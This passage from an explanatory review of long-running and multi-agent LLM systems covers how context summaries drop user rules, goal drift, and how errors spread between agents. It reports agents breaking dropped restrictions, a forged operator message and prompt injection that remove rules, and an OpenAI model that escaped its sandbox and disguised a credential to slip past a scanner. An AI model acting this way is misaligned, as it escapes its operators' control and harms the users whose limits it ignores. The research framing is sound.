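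The main result is much firmer. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 sessions where the summary kept it, and in 38 per cent of the 315 where it did not. An agent whose summary lacks the rule behaves much like one that never received it. Chen also checked that context length was not the cause. GLM-5.1 never broke a visible rule in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens. When Chen supplied a summary that omitted the rule, the model broke it in 60 per cent of sessions, but it never did so when the same summary included the rule.

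Whether an agent breaks its rules depends more on the model that writes the summary than on the model that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7 per cent of sessions when it worked from its own summaries and in 53 per cent when it worked from DeepSeek's. A developer who saves money by having a different model write the summaries may change how safely the agent behaves.

Summarizing the context increased violations most for rules that the model could learn only from that context. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for norms that training already supports, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. A safety test focused on well-known harms would miss most of this increase.

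Chen's sessions were short and the summaries heavily compressed, so the 30 per cent figure is not an estimate for commercial products. Cutting the word limit for summaries from 300 to 15 lowered the share that kept the rule, from 88 per cent to 23. But the effect also appeared in ready-made software. Agents running DeepSeek-V4 broke the rule in 13 of 20 sessions with a summarising memory in LangGraph, and in all 20 sessions with an AutoGen component that discards the oldest messages.

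Outsiders can cause the same loss on purpose, because the summariser also reads documents and tool results that other people wrote. Chen's standard attempt to get a rule left out of the summary did not work on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the most effective of several variants led to violations in 65 per cent of sessions. Developers therefore need to protect the summariser against prompt injection as carefully as the agent.

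### A restriction that disappears at the second summary

Suppose the agent replacing the payment library writes its first summary after about 27 rounds and its second after about 54. The text about the database might change as follows.

| Point in the run | What the context says about the database |
|---|---|
| Start | "Leave the live customer database alone. Use the test copy." |
| After the first summary | "Tests run on the test copy. User wants the live database left alone." |
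| After the second summary | "Tests run on the test copy." |

The second summariser's input has one line about the live database among 27 rounds of edits and test results that didn't involve that database. The summariser keeps the fact that helps the work continue and drops the restriction. In round 60 the test copy stops responding. The agent finds the live database's address in a settings file, and its context no longer contains any reason not to use it. Later summaries can't restore the restriction because each one starts from the previous summary.

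In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) measured such losses in stronger coding agents on ProgramBench, whose instructions forbid copying the original program, going online, and submitting anything but an original implementation. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of these three rules and the tenth left out 1.93, even though the models were explicitly prompted to include constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 lost an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 lost 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.73. The GPT models also compacted more often, so they probably produced most of the late summaries, which may explain part of the rise over a run.

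The researchers also studied 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The next summary in each session lost, overall, 6 per cent of the instructions about features to build, but 37 per cent of those about what to leave alone. If each summary independently had a 63 per cent chance of keeping such a restriction, the restriction would survive two summaries 40 per cent of the time and five summaries 10 per cent of the time. The true odds may be better, because a restriction that has survived one summary is already short and clearly worded.

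An agent can reread its code to see what feature it was building, but nothing in a file shows that the user wants it left alone. This also explains why ordinary benchmarks don't detect lost instructions. When Salle and colleagues made Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 compact their context more often, the models' scores hardly changed.

The agents in their study began cheating before the first compaction, so the study does not show that losing the rules made them cheat. An agent that is already breaking a rule may also have little reason to restate it. The evidence that lost rules lead to forbidden actions comes from Chen's short sessions and the inbox experiment, which mostly tested smaller or older models than those now used for long coding jobs.

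### Drift away from the assigned goal

An agent may also gradually stop pursuing its assigned goal, which researchers call goal drift. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) found signs of it in every agent tested, in runs of more than 100,000 tokens. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. The agent runs a fictional investment fund and has to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders urge it to favour the environment. The drift score runs from 0 to 1. When the fund has invested its whole budget, the score is the share of money in stocks that serve the wrong goal.

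Over 30 steps, only the older GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal. The researchers then had newer models continue from a transcript in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the original goal. A transcript full of wrong decisions can thus sway a model that would not have made them itself. A model's own transcript can have the same effect. When the researchers changed the goal in the standing instructions halfway through a run, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old one.

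In another test, the agent had to cut emissions for a while and then switch to profit. Most models that took over such a run drifted more when the emissions phase had lasted 32 steps than when it had lasted 16. Much of this drift was inertia, as the models put new money into profitable stocks but did not sell their existing holdings. Some of it came from unclear instructions, since GPT-5-mini stopped drifting once the prompt specified that the budget included those holdings. Most models also recovered fully in a simpler simulation of a hospital emergency room. The results therefore depend heavily on the task, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

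The most recent evidence from a developer is OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. OpenAI gives no figures, so outsiders cannot judge how large the improvement was. It also does not say whether the instructions had faded or compaction had removed them.

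In one of OpenAI's examples, staff told a model to post its results only to Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to submit them on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, apparently giving them priority over the staff's, and spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to do so.

### What repeating, pinning and enforcing can do

Repeating a rule is the simplest remedy. Gamage recommends doing so at least every seven turns for Qwen 3.5 and every ten for Mistral Large 3, roughly when each model began using bullet points in more than half of its reports. Gamage claims that this restores compliance but reports no test of it. Wang and colleagues did test repetition after compaction. When the user restated the instruction to wait, the share of sessions with unapproved deletions fell from 30 to 13 per cent, so more than a third of the violations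 remained.

Stating a rule more forcefully before compaction also has a limited effect. In one set-up, 24 per cent of summaries kept the rule, rising to 38 per cent when it was introduced as an important constraint. Repeating a rule uses few tokens. A 47-token rule repeated every ten rounds adds 4,700 tokens over a thousand rounds. It is harder to ensure that a person or program still has the rule and repeats it.

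Pinning solves that problem because the software keeps the instruction's exact wording outside the summary and reinserts it after every compaction. In Chen's main experiment, pinning reduced violations to zero for all seven models and added about 47 tokens per compaction. It did not make the agents overcautious, as they completed 99 per cent of permitted actions, compared with 90 per cent when the rule was just somewhere in the context. Placing the rule in the system message, which many frameworks leave out of compaction, worked equally well, but only the software's operator can write there.

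Agents broke a pinned rule in 17 per cent of sessions when a recent message, falsely presented as coming from the operator, withdrew it. The rate was 10 per cent when the pinned text said that nothing in the conversation could override the rule. A model cannot tell from text alone who wrote it, so genuine changes to the rules need a separate channel that only the operator can use. The software also needs a way to remove pinned rules, or outdated ones will block legitimate work.

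Someone also has to decide which instructions to keep out of the summary. *RECAP* (2026) describes a design that leaves the task instruction and the most recent steps unsummarised, which protects a rule in the opening request but not one that the user adds much later. Wang and colleagues had a small model read every user message and copy any lasting rule to a list. The lists kept 90 to 95 per cent of the rules, while ordinary summaries in the same tests kept 1 to 12 per cent. Making the lists took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens. However, the small model reads only user messages, so it would miss rules in a policy file that the agent opens, which is how Gamage's models received theirs.

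Saving the full history to disk did not improve task scores when Salle and colleagues tried it. They did not measure whether it helped the agent follow rules, but an agent whose summary omits a restriction has little reason to look for it. Training the model to write better summaries is difficult because the reward usually depends on the outcome of the whole run. *RECAP* notes that this gives only an indirect signal about any one summary. If breaking a rule does not lower the reward, the model may get no signal to keep that rule in its summaries.

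A rule enforced in software holds even if the agent's context no longer includes it. In the payment job, the developer can give the agent a password for the test copy but not for the live database, so the restriction holds even if the second summary leaves it out. This works for any rule a program can check, such as a spending limit or a list of permitted email addresses. However, the developer has to foresee and set up each rule, and a limit that is too strict will block legitimate work. Rules that need judgement are harder to enforce. Salle and colleagues, for example, needed another language model to examine the evidence on whether a ProgramBench submission was original.

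A persistent agent may also look for a way around the barrier, as OpenAI's model did with its sandbox. On another task, a scanner blocked one of the same model's commands because it contained a login credential, and the model disguised the credential to get past the scanner. Software limits on long runs therefore have to withstand hours of attempts to get around them. OpenAI has added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it.

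## How several model instances divide a task, and what they gain

A single agent on a long job loses information when its context is compacted, and a team loses information when its members pass messages to each other. Whether a team does better than one agent depends largely on which loss is greater and how many extra tokens the team uses. This matters for safety because testing a single instance may not show what a group can do.

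### Four ways to arrange the work

Suppose one instance in the payment job finds that the old library rounds refunds down. It suspects, but hasn't checked, that the monthly accounts rely on this. Another instance is rewriting those accounts, and how the instances are arranged determines whether the warning reaches it in time.

In the simplest arrangement, instances run in parallel without seeing one another's work, and a program or another model collects the results. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested a version in which the collector joins the results without comparing them. The instances cannot correct one another, so if one finds a warning about refunds, it arrives only after another has finished the accounts.

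An orchestrator has more control. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans the research and saves its plan outside the context window, in case the context exceeds the 200,000-token limit. The lead gives each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and limits on the task. The subagents search and report back, and the lead can discard a finding or send out more subagents. Early on, vague briefs caused problems. When the lead asked for research on the semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains.

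Those subagents could not coordinate with one another, and the lead could not redirect them until the whole batch had finished. A subagent would have to include the warning about refunds in its report to the lead, which would then have to pass it on in a new brief. Anthropic has since let Claude Code subagents message each other directly, if Claude named them when it created them.

In a chain of specialists, each instance completes one stage and passes a note to the next, for example from analyst to programmer to tester. The next instance sees only the note, not the work behind it. It can reject an earlier conclusion, but if the analyst's note omits a warning, later instances have no reason to look for it.

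Peers share a forum, a task list or a code repository. Any of them can post a warning there and any other can read it, though nothing forces them to. In Claude Code's agent teams, a lock prevents two teammates from claiming the same task, and no teammate can claim a task until the tasks it depends on are complete. Authority among peers is often weak. For example, the lead of an agent team can ask a teammate to shut down, but the teammate can refuse and explain why. The user can still stop the teammate directly.

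### What a summary leaves out

In the payment job, a subagent might report that refund rounding does not affect the accounts after opening only one of the four relevant files. The orchestrator receives only the report, so it cannot easily tell a checked result from a guess.

Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes this problem in the AI Village, where 27 agents share a group chat and pursue open-ended goals for weeks. The agents regularly condense their memories, and they may keep a note that an agent checked a document thoroughly but drop the doubts about the check. Other agents then build on that note. Fuller records did not solve the problem, because the agents wrote onboarding guides without pointing newcomers to them and rediscovered lessons they had already written down. These are field observations with no comparison group.

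Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a test of how well peer agents pool information. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, while the decisive facts were spread among individual members. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, but groups running the other models did so only 17 to 36 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

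### When a fresh context is worth the handoff

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a mathematical reason to expect that summaries hurt. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* the full context and *M* a message written from *C*. By the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, the message cannot contain more information about the answer than the context does:

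I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*).

An agent that has *C* can always write *M* itself and answer from that, so at its best it can match any agent that has only *M*.

Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that require several linked facts. They gave a single agent and five multi-agent designs the same budget of thinking tokens. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0 per cent across four models and two question sets, compared with 38.0 for a debate between agents and 37.6 for a chain. No multi-agent design had a clear lead with larger budgets either. The single agent fell behind only at 100 tokens, which was too few for useful reasoning. But the margins were small, and on one question set Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66 per cent with a chain or a debate and 60 per cent as a single agent.

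The mathematical argument assumes that an agent makes perfect use of its context, which real models don't. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, therefore weigh the cost of a long context against the cost of a handoff. Suppose each token in the window adds about *λ* to the chance of failure at a step, and each step adds *k* tokens. A note to the next agent is *s* tokens long and adds a further *h* to the chance of failure, because it leaves things out. At step *t*, a single agent carries *kt* tokens of accumulated work, while a fresh agent that does only that step carries *s* + *k*. Over *L* steps, the fresh agents have the lower total cost when

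*L* > 2(*h* + *λs*) / (*λk*).

Anchan and Sen's illustrative values are *k* = 400, *s* = 300, *λ* = 0.000005 and *h* = 0.02. The right-hand side is then 21.5, so dividing the task is worthwhile if it has 22 or more steps. If longer contexts did no harm, *λ* would be zero and dividing the task would never be worthwhile. Tran and Kiela's argument describes this case.

They then had the small open model gpt-oss-20b keep a running balance in a ledger. Each entry added about 400 tokens, and some entries referred to earlier ones only by number. Either one agent handled the whole ledger, or a series of agents each handled five entries and passed a note to the next. The single agent got every scored entry right in 50 per cent of ledgers with 20 entries, and the series did so in 69 per cent. The figures were 6 and 24 per cent with 50 entries, and 0 and 11 per cent with 100.

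For a ledger of 100 entries, the series also read 0.2 million input tokens, while the single agent read 2 million because it reread its growing context at every step. Discounts for repeated text would narrow the difference in cost. The model was also unusually sensitive to length. Its failure rate per entry rose from under 3 per cent below 2,000 tokens to 71 per cent above 36,000. For a model that handles long contexts better, dividing the ledger would become worthwhile only at a much greater length.

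How well the task is divided matters too. Anchan and Sen cite an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues, who used a task in which investors' transactions are buried in long price tables. A division of labour designed by experts raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5. Automated multi-agent frameworks gained at most 6.6 points, at two to five times the cost. The experts' design raised GPT-4o's score only from 22.1 to 22.6, probably because the model could not do the individual parts reliably.

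### Which tasks gain from more agents

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. The teams were independent agents, an orchestrator with subagents, peers, and a hybrid in which an orchestrator's subagents can also message one another. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every arrangement had the same total computing budget, so each team member could do less work than a single agent. The changes below are relative to the single agent's score.

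| Task | Single agent's score | Highest reported change | Lowest reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | 34.9% | +80.8%, orchestrator | +57%, independent |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | +9.2%, peers | −35%, independent |
| Office tasks (WorkBench) | 62.9% | +5.6%, peers | −11%, independent |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | +1.7%, independent | −19.2%, orchestrator |
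| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −2.1%, hybrid | −14.9%, independent |
| Planning in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −39.1%, hybrid | −70.0%, independent |

Across all tasks and teams, the average change was −0.3 per cent. Financial analysis gained the most because subagents can work on separate parts of it. One can read the news about a merger while another reads the regulatory filings and a third assesses the effect on operations. In PlanCraft, however, each step depends on the one before. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks and finished in three turns. The team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, so it used much of its budget on messages.

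Kim and colleagues also conclude that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. This is a useful but uncertain rule of thumb. They derive the threshold from a statistical interaction between the single agent's score and the number of agents, and after a stricter test they treat that interaction as only a directional pattern. Peers still improved on the single agent's 62.9 per cent in WorkBench, and the orchestrator did worse than the single agent on Terminal-Bench, where the single agent scored well below the threshold. The software and command-line results come from only 20 tasks per combination, so each score could easily be off by 20 percentage points.

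### What a team costs

Teams usually use more tokens than single agents, although the ledger experiment was an exception. Anthropic found in 2025 that agents used about four times as many tokens as ordinary chats and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many as a single agent. *Why Claude Code Sub-Agents Cost 7x More Tokens*, a blog post by the vendor MindStudio, cites Anthropic's documentation for a factor of about seven when Claude Code teammates run in planning mode.

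Kim and colleagues found that teams with an orchestrator had about a third as many successes per token as a single agent, and hybrid teams had a fifth as many. But they also say that every arrangement used the same number of reasoning tokens. Both can be true only if the per-token figures include other tokens, such as those in messages that agents have to reread.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured teams of agents that built web applications. Each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, but the team's total kept rising as it grew. This result covers only token use, so it does not show that eight agents built the best applications. Morph's *Claude Code Agent Teams* (2026), another vendor's page, puts the cost of a 100,000-line compiler written by 16 Claude agents at $20,000. The agents used two billion input tokens over about 2,000 sessions.

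Teams of model instances may owe much of their gain to using more tokens. On an internal research test, Anthropic's system, with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, scored 90.2 per cent higher than Opus 4 alone. It listed the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, which the single agent, searching sequentially, failed to do. When Anthropic analysed results on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens. A single agent given as many tokens might have closed part of the gap, but more slowly, since working in parallel cut research time by up to 90 per cent on complex queries.

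### A joint search for software vulnerabilities

In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of whether coordination helps agents find security flaws. It gave 45 agents the same prompt, their own virtual machines and a shared forum, and asked them to look for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each finding was valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent agents to particular parts of the code.

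With Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinated group found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, or about ten per million, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about three per million. However, about half of the group's findings came from outside the core directories where the independent agents had to search. Within those directories, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable per token. By its rounded figures, the group still found about five vulnerabilities per million tokens there, compared with three for the independent agents, but 21 findings are too few to be sure of the difference.

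Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared in both sets, so the group missed nine of the 21 that the independent agents found, even though it used four times as many tokens. The group kept finding new vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate, so a shorter run would have found far fewer. The choice of model also mattered greatly, since a coordinated group running Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41.

The agents in the group built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, which suggests that working together helped. But they were also free to choose where to look. Anthropic does not report a run in which 45 agents had the same freedom but no forum, so the experiment cannot separate the value of communication from the value of searching more widely.

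### Eighty agents and one game

In most large software projects the parts depend on one another, unlike in a search for vulnerabilities, where one agent's miss does not break another's work. Anthropic tested agents on this kind of interdependent project by having groups of 10 to 80 build a text-based fantasy game for the web in 12 hours. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each group shared a forum and a code repository. The groups ran on five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

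Anthropic measured how many pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) the group merged, and how much agents worked on the same files. An agent scores zero on the second measure if nobody else has written any of the code in its files, and close to one if it mostly makes small additions to files written by others.

Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 coordinated worst. In groups of 80, their agents opened 876 and 980 pull requests but merged few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. The share of pull requests merged fell steeply for both models as the groups grew from 10 to 80 agents.

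Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because their agents hardly worked together. The typical agent kept to files it had written almost entirely itself, so there was little to conflict with. Judged by merge rate alone, these isolated agents would have looked like good collaborators. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with substantial work on shared files.

Changing how the agents were organised made little difference. Anthropic tried assigning roles such as artistic direction and play testing, and making one agent the chief executive. Every version of the game was bad, with a confusing interface and a pace unsuited to human players. The newer models solved much of the problem of merging code, but Anthropic says they still need considerable human direction for this kind of work.

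### What a test of one instance can miss

A test of one instance is most likely to understate what a group can do when instances can make many separate attempts and a program can check the results, as is often the case in finding security flaws. If each run succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. A model that succeeds in 10 per cent of runs would therefore have an 88 per cent chance of at least one success in 20 runs.

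But copies of one model tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their code branch the same name. If all 20 runs succeeded or failed together half the time, the chance of at least one success would fall from 88 to 49 per cent. If nobody could check the answers, the group would also need another way to recognise the right one, and a majority vote would rarely find it when each run is right only 10 per cent of the time.

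Single-agent tests can also underestimate what a model can do when the task is too long for one context. In the ledger experiment, the single agent never succeeded on 100 entries, but a series of agents running the same model sometimes did.

A low token budget causes a different error by hiding abilities that, on some tasks, a single agent would show with a larger budget. Kim and colleagues kept budgets equal to isolate the effect of how the agents were arranged, but an attacker with money can spend more.

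Adding instances helps little when each step depends on the last, when one instance already does the job reliably, or when the model cannot do the individual parts. In these cases, a test of one instance is a reasonable guide to what a team can do, though the PlanCraft results suggest it may overstate the team's performance on the same budget.

But a disappointing team result is weak evidence that teams can't do better. An evaluator who had tried only the automated frameworks on the price-table task would have seen a gain of at most 6.6 points and missed the 39.5-point gain that GPT-5 got from the experts' design.

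## How errors spread from one agent to another

A mistake stays in one agent's transcript until another agent reads it. Suppose the subagent in the payment job wrongly reported that refund rounding does not affect the accounts. The orchestrator copies this into its plan, and another agent follows the plan when it rewrites the accounts. A fourth agent writes tests that check the accounts against the same plan, so all the tests pass even though the mistake is now in four transcripts.

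### The arithmetic of chains and votes

Suppose a job has 20 steps, each step goes right 98 per cent of the time, and one wrong step spoils the result. If the steps fail independently, the job succeeds with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent. If a check after each step repairs 80 per cent of errors, the failure rate per step drops from 2 to 0.4 per cent, and the job succeeds with probability 0.996²⁰, or about 92 per cent. Even an imperfect check is valuable in a long chain, provided it does not spoil correct steps.

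Suppose five agents answer a question by majority vote, and each is wrong 20 per cent of the time. The majority is wrong only 5.8 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, but 20 per cent of the time if they always err together, in which case four of the five agents add nothing.

Real teams fall in between. If the five agents all give the same answer to half the questions and answer the other half independently, the majority is wrong 12.9 per cent of the time. Adding more agents cannot bring this below 10 per cent, because it does not help with the half that they all answer the same way.

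### Teams with and without a central check

When agents work in parallel on separate parts of a job, each one adds a chance of failure. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives a limit on this effect. Suppose *n* agents each make an error with probability *p*, and any error that survives spoils the result. The team then fails more often than a single agent by a factor of

(1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*) / *p*,

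which is never more than *n*. If an orchestrator reads all the results and catches a share *d* of the errors, *p*(1 − *d*) replaces the *p* inside the brackets. With 20 agents that each err 2 per cent of the time, the factor is 16.6 without a check and 3.9 with one that catches 80 per cent of errors.

Kim and colleagues measured how much different team structures amplified errors, and report a factor of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for agents under an orchestrator. These factors describe errors within the transcripts, not how much more often teams failed than single agents. A single agent already failed 37 to 68 per cent of tasks on the six benchmarks, so the failure rate could not even have tripled. The gap between the two factors is more informative than either number. Catching errors doesn't guarantee a better result, since the team with an orchestrator did worse than the independent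 agents on command-line tasks.

### How a single false claim spreads

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model the spread of one false claim in much the same way as epidemiologists model a disease. Let *sᵢ*(*t*) be the probability that agent *i* relies on the claim in round *t*. In the next round, it is

*sᵢ*(*t*+1) = (1 − *δ*) *sᵢ*(*t*) + (1 − *sᵢ*(*t*)) × [1 − ∏(1 − *β sⱼ*(*t*))].

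*β* is the chance that an agent adopts the claim after reading it in another agent's message, and *δ* is the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it. The product runs over every agent *j* whose messages agent *i* reads. The first term covers agents that already hold the claim and keep it, and the second covers agents that adopt it from at least one source.

Whether a rare claim starts to grow also depends on the network of who reads whom. Imagine that one agent holds a token, and that in each round every agent sends a copy of each token it holds along all its outgoing links and keeps none. The spectral radius, *ρ*, is the factor by which the number of tokens grows per round in the long run. In a group of five where everyone reads everyone else, it is 4. For an orchestrator that exchanges messages with four subagents it is 2, and in a one-way chain it is zero because the tokens run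 off the end. Xie and colleagues define the risk as

*R* = *βρ* / *δ*,

and the claim initially spreads if *R* is above 1.

They estimated *β* and *δ* separately for each arrangement.

| Arrangement | *β* | *δ* | Final share of agents relying on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub with workers | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| Chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with sideways links | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
| Everyone reads everyone | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

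With the values in the last row, a claim held by one of five agents would reach an average of 49 per cent of the group after one round, 78 per cent after two and 92 per cent after three.

The equation fits the observed curves closely, but *R* is less useful for comparing designs. In this group of five, *R* is about 59, and it would fall below 1 only if agents adopted fewer than 1 per cent of the false claims they read. With a hub, *δ* is zero and *R* cannot be calculated. In a strictly one-way chain, *R* is zero, although the claim can still reach the last agent. Xie and colleagues call *R* a heuristic and not a calibrated predictor of risk.

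In the main experiment, researchers put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into the standing instructions of a team's first agent. In five of the six software frameworks tested, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in some teams with a reviewer. The claim moved through chains one agent at a time, but in teams with a hub it spread to all the workers once the hub adopted it.

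A claim that began at the hub reached the whole team, while one that began with a worker reached only 10 per cent of it in one framework and 16 per cent in another. An orchestrator can therefore stop its subagents' errors, but its own errors spread the furthest.

Ordinary mistakes may spread less than these results suggest. When the researchers put a plain false claim into a message rather than into standing instructions, it rarely affected the team's final result. The main exception was the MetaGPT framework, where the claim affected the result in 47 per cent of runs on maths and logic problems. The two tests measured different outcomes, but agents may also have good reason to trust their instructions more than another agent's message. The main experiment therefore resembles an error in a shared project file more than a bad report from one agent.

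Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct over time. Their evidence is that a correction at step 2 came after an average of 1.0 rounds of polluted work, and a correction at step 6 came after 3.9. This measures how much work the team would have to redo, but not whether agents become less willing to accept a correction.

### Predicting the spread from each agent's behaviour

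The adoption equation gives every agent the same *β* and *δ*, although some agents are more easily misled than others. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) propose REPA, a model that measures each agent separately. They run a team twice on the same question, once normally and once with an error added. A language model then scores how much each agent's input and output changed between the runs. It gives separate scores, from 0 to 1, for factual errors, hallucinations, departures from the source and irrelevant content.

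From many such pairs, REPA estimates how incoming messages change an agent's input and how that change affects its output. In the simplest case, with one kind of error and a chain of agents, each agent multiplies the error by some number. Five agents that each pass on 80 per cent of it leave 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent. If each agent instead makes it 10 per cent larger, it grows to 161 per cent. For any arrangement, the predicted change in the final output is

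*ŷ* = *C*(*I* + *W* + *W*² + … + *Wᴸ*)*MBz*.

The error *z* enters at the agents specified by *B*, and *M* describes how each agent responds to its input. The identity matrix *I* accounts for agents that receive the error directly. Each multiplication by *W* carries the error one agent further, up to the longest path of *L* links, and *C* selects the final output.

Yu and colleagues tested six kinds of team on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, using three Qwen models. They scored predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 when the test conditions are ranked in exactly the right order, from least to most affected, and about 0 when the ranking is no better than chance. REPA averaged 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a model that went straight from the added error to the final output and ignored the agents in between. On ErrPropBench-10, a benchmark the researchers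 built with 1,500 questions in ten areas, the correlation for REPA averaged 0.81 but ranged from 0.50 to 0.93.

REPA is much better at ranking conditions than at predicting the size of the effect. On HotpotQA, its average error was 0.23, compared with 0.25 for the direct model. REPA predicts how much an answer's content will change, not whether the answer will be wrong. The researchers later checked their scoring model against GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, but they note that this check does not validate the older scores behind the main predictions.

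In the same experiments, a factual error in material that all the agents shared lowered average accuracy across the six kinds of team by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received the error, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. For the payment job, this suggests checking the shared project file before checking any one agent's report.

REPA can also help decide which agent to repair. Yu and colleagues disabled selected agents' functions, then let each repair method restore the original instructions of at most one agent. When REPA chose the agent, accuracy rose from 17 to 31 per cent, close to the intact team's 32 per cent. The test used a small Qwen model on a task that was hard for it, so the result may not carry over to stronger teams.

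### Errors passed on, corrected and introduced

In *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways an agent may handle another agent's message. It may accept an error and pass it on, notice an error and correct it, or receive a right answer and replace it with a wrong one. Models of error propagation that assume an agent's errors come only from other agents' messages leave out the third case.

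Their method, IE-Prop, estimates the risk that an agent's answer is wrong by looking at the message it received as well as its reply. For each exchange, it learns one effect for when the sender was right, *δ*⁰, and another for when the sender was wrong, *δ*¹. (These are unrelated to the *δ* in the adoption equation.) It doesn't know which applies, so it weights them by the sender's own estimated risk, *r*:

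log-odds of receiver's error = *b* + Σ[(1 − *r*) *δ*⁰ + *r δ*¹].

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of an error to the chance of no error. The term *b* comes from the receiver's own signs of uncertainty, and the sum covers all the agents that sent the receiver messages.

Suppose these signs alone suggest a 20 per cent risk, and the receiver appears to have simply accepted the message, so *δ*⁰ is −1 and *δ*¹ is 2. The receiver's estimated risk is then 11 per cent if the sender's risk is 10 per cent, and 58 per cent if the sender's is 90 per cent. If the receiver had visibly found and fixed a mistake, *δ*¹ could be negative, in which case a wrong message would not raise the receiver's estimated risk.

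Ganguly and colleagues measured how often the method gave a higher risk to a wrong final answer than to a right one, where guessing would score 0.5. In 46 of 54 comparisons on maths and medical questions, it did better than an otherwise similar method that used only the receiver's text. In chains of agents, passing the risk estimates from step to step raised the average score from 0.631 to 0.655. This gain is modest, and the scores are still too low to justify relying on the method for important decisions.

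In chains that used the largest model tested, an older method that treats errors as contamination did better than IE-Prop in four of the six comparisons. All the models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters. IE-Prop also can't estimate anything until the receiver has replied, so it can flag a bad exchange for a rerun but cannot prevent it.

### Why copies of one model make the same mistake

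Two copies of one model that receive the same brief are likely to misread it in the same way. Unlike people in a team, who differ in training, experience and habits, the copies differ only in their context, the software around them and the small random element in how they choose words.

Anthropic observed a strong tendency for agents to make the same choices. In its game experiment, 18 of 30 agents named their branch "mvp-game-loop". In a fiction workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title. When another group was free to build anything impressive, more than half chose either a ray tracer, which renders images by following beams of light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Although these agents could talk to one another, those on similar projects ran into similar failures.

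Identical choices can also cause trouble when no single choice is a mistake. In another experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote background programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests but only 117 accepted jobs. Frequent requests might have worked well for one agent, but they stopped working when all the agents made them.

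Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, because they will have different contexts and come from different developers. That variety should help when agents vote, but it may make cooperation harder. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that debates between copies of the same model had fewer communication failures than debates between different models, but more failures to correct errors. They suggest that copies coordinate easily but share blind spots.

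### Whom to believe
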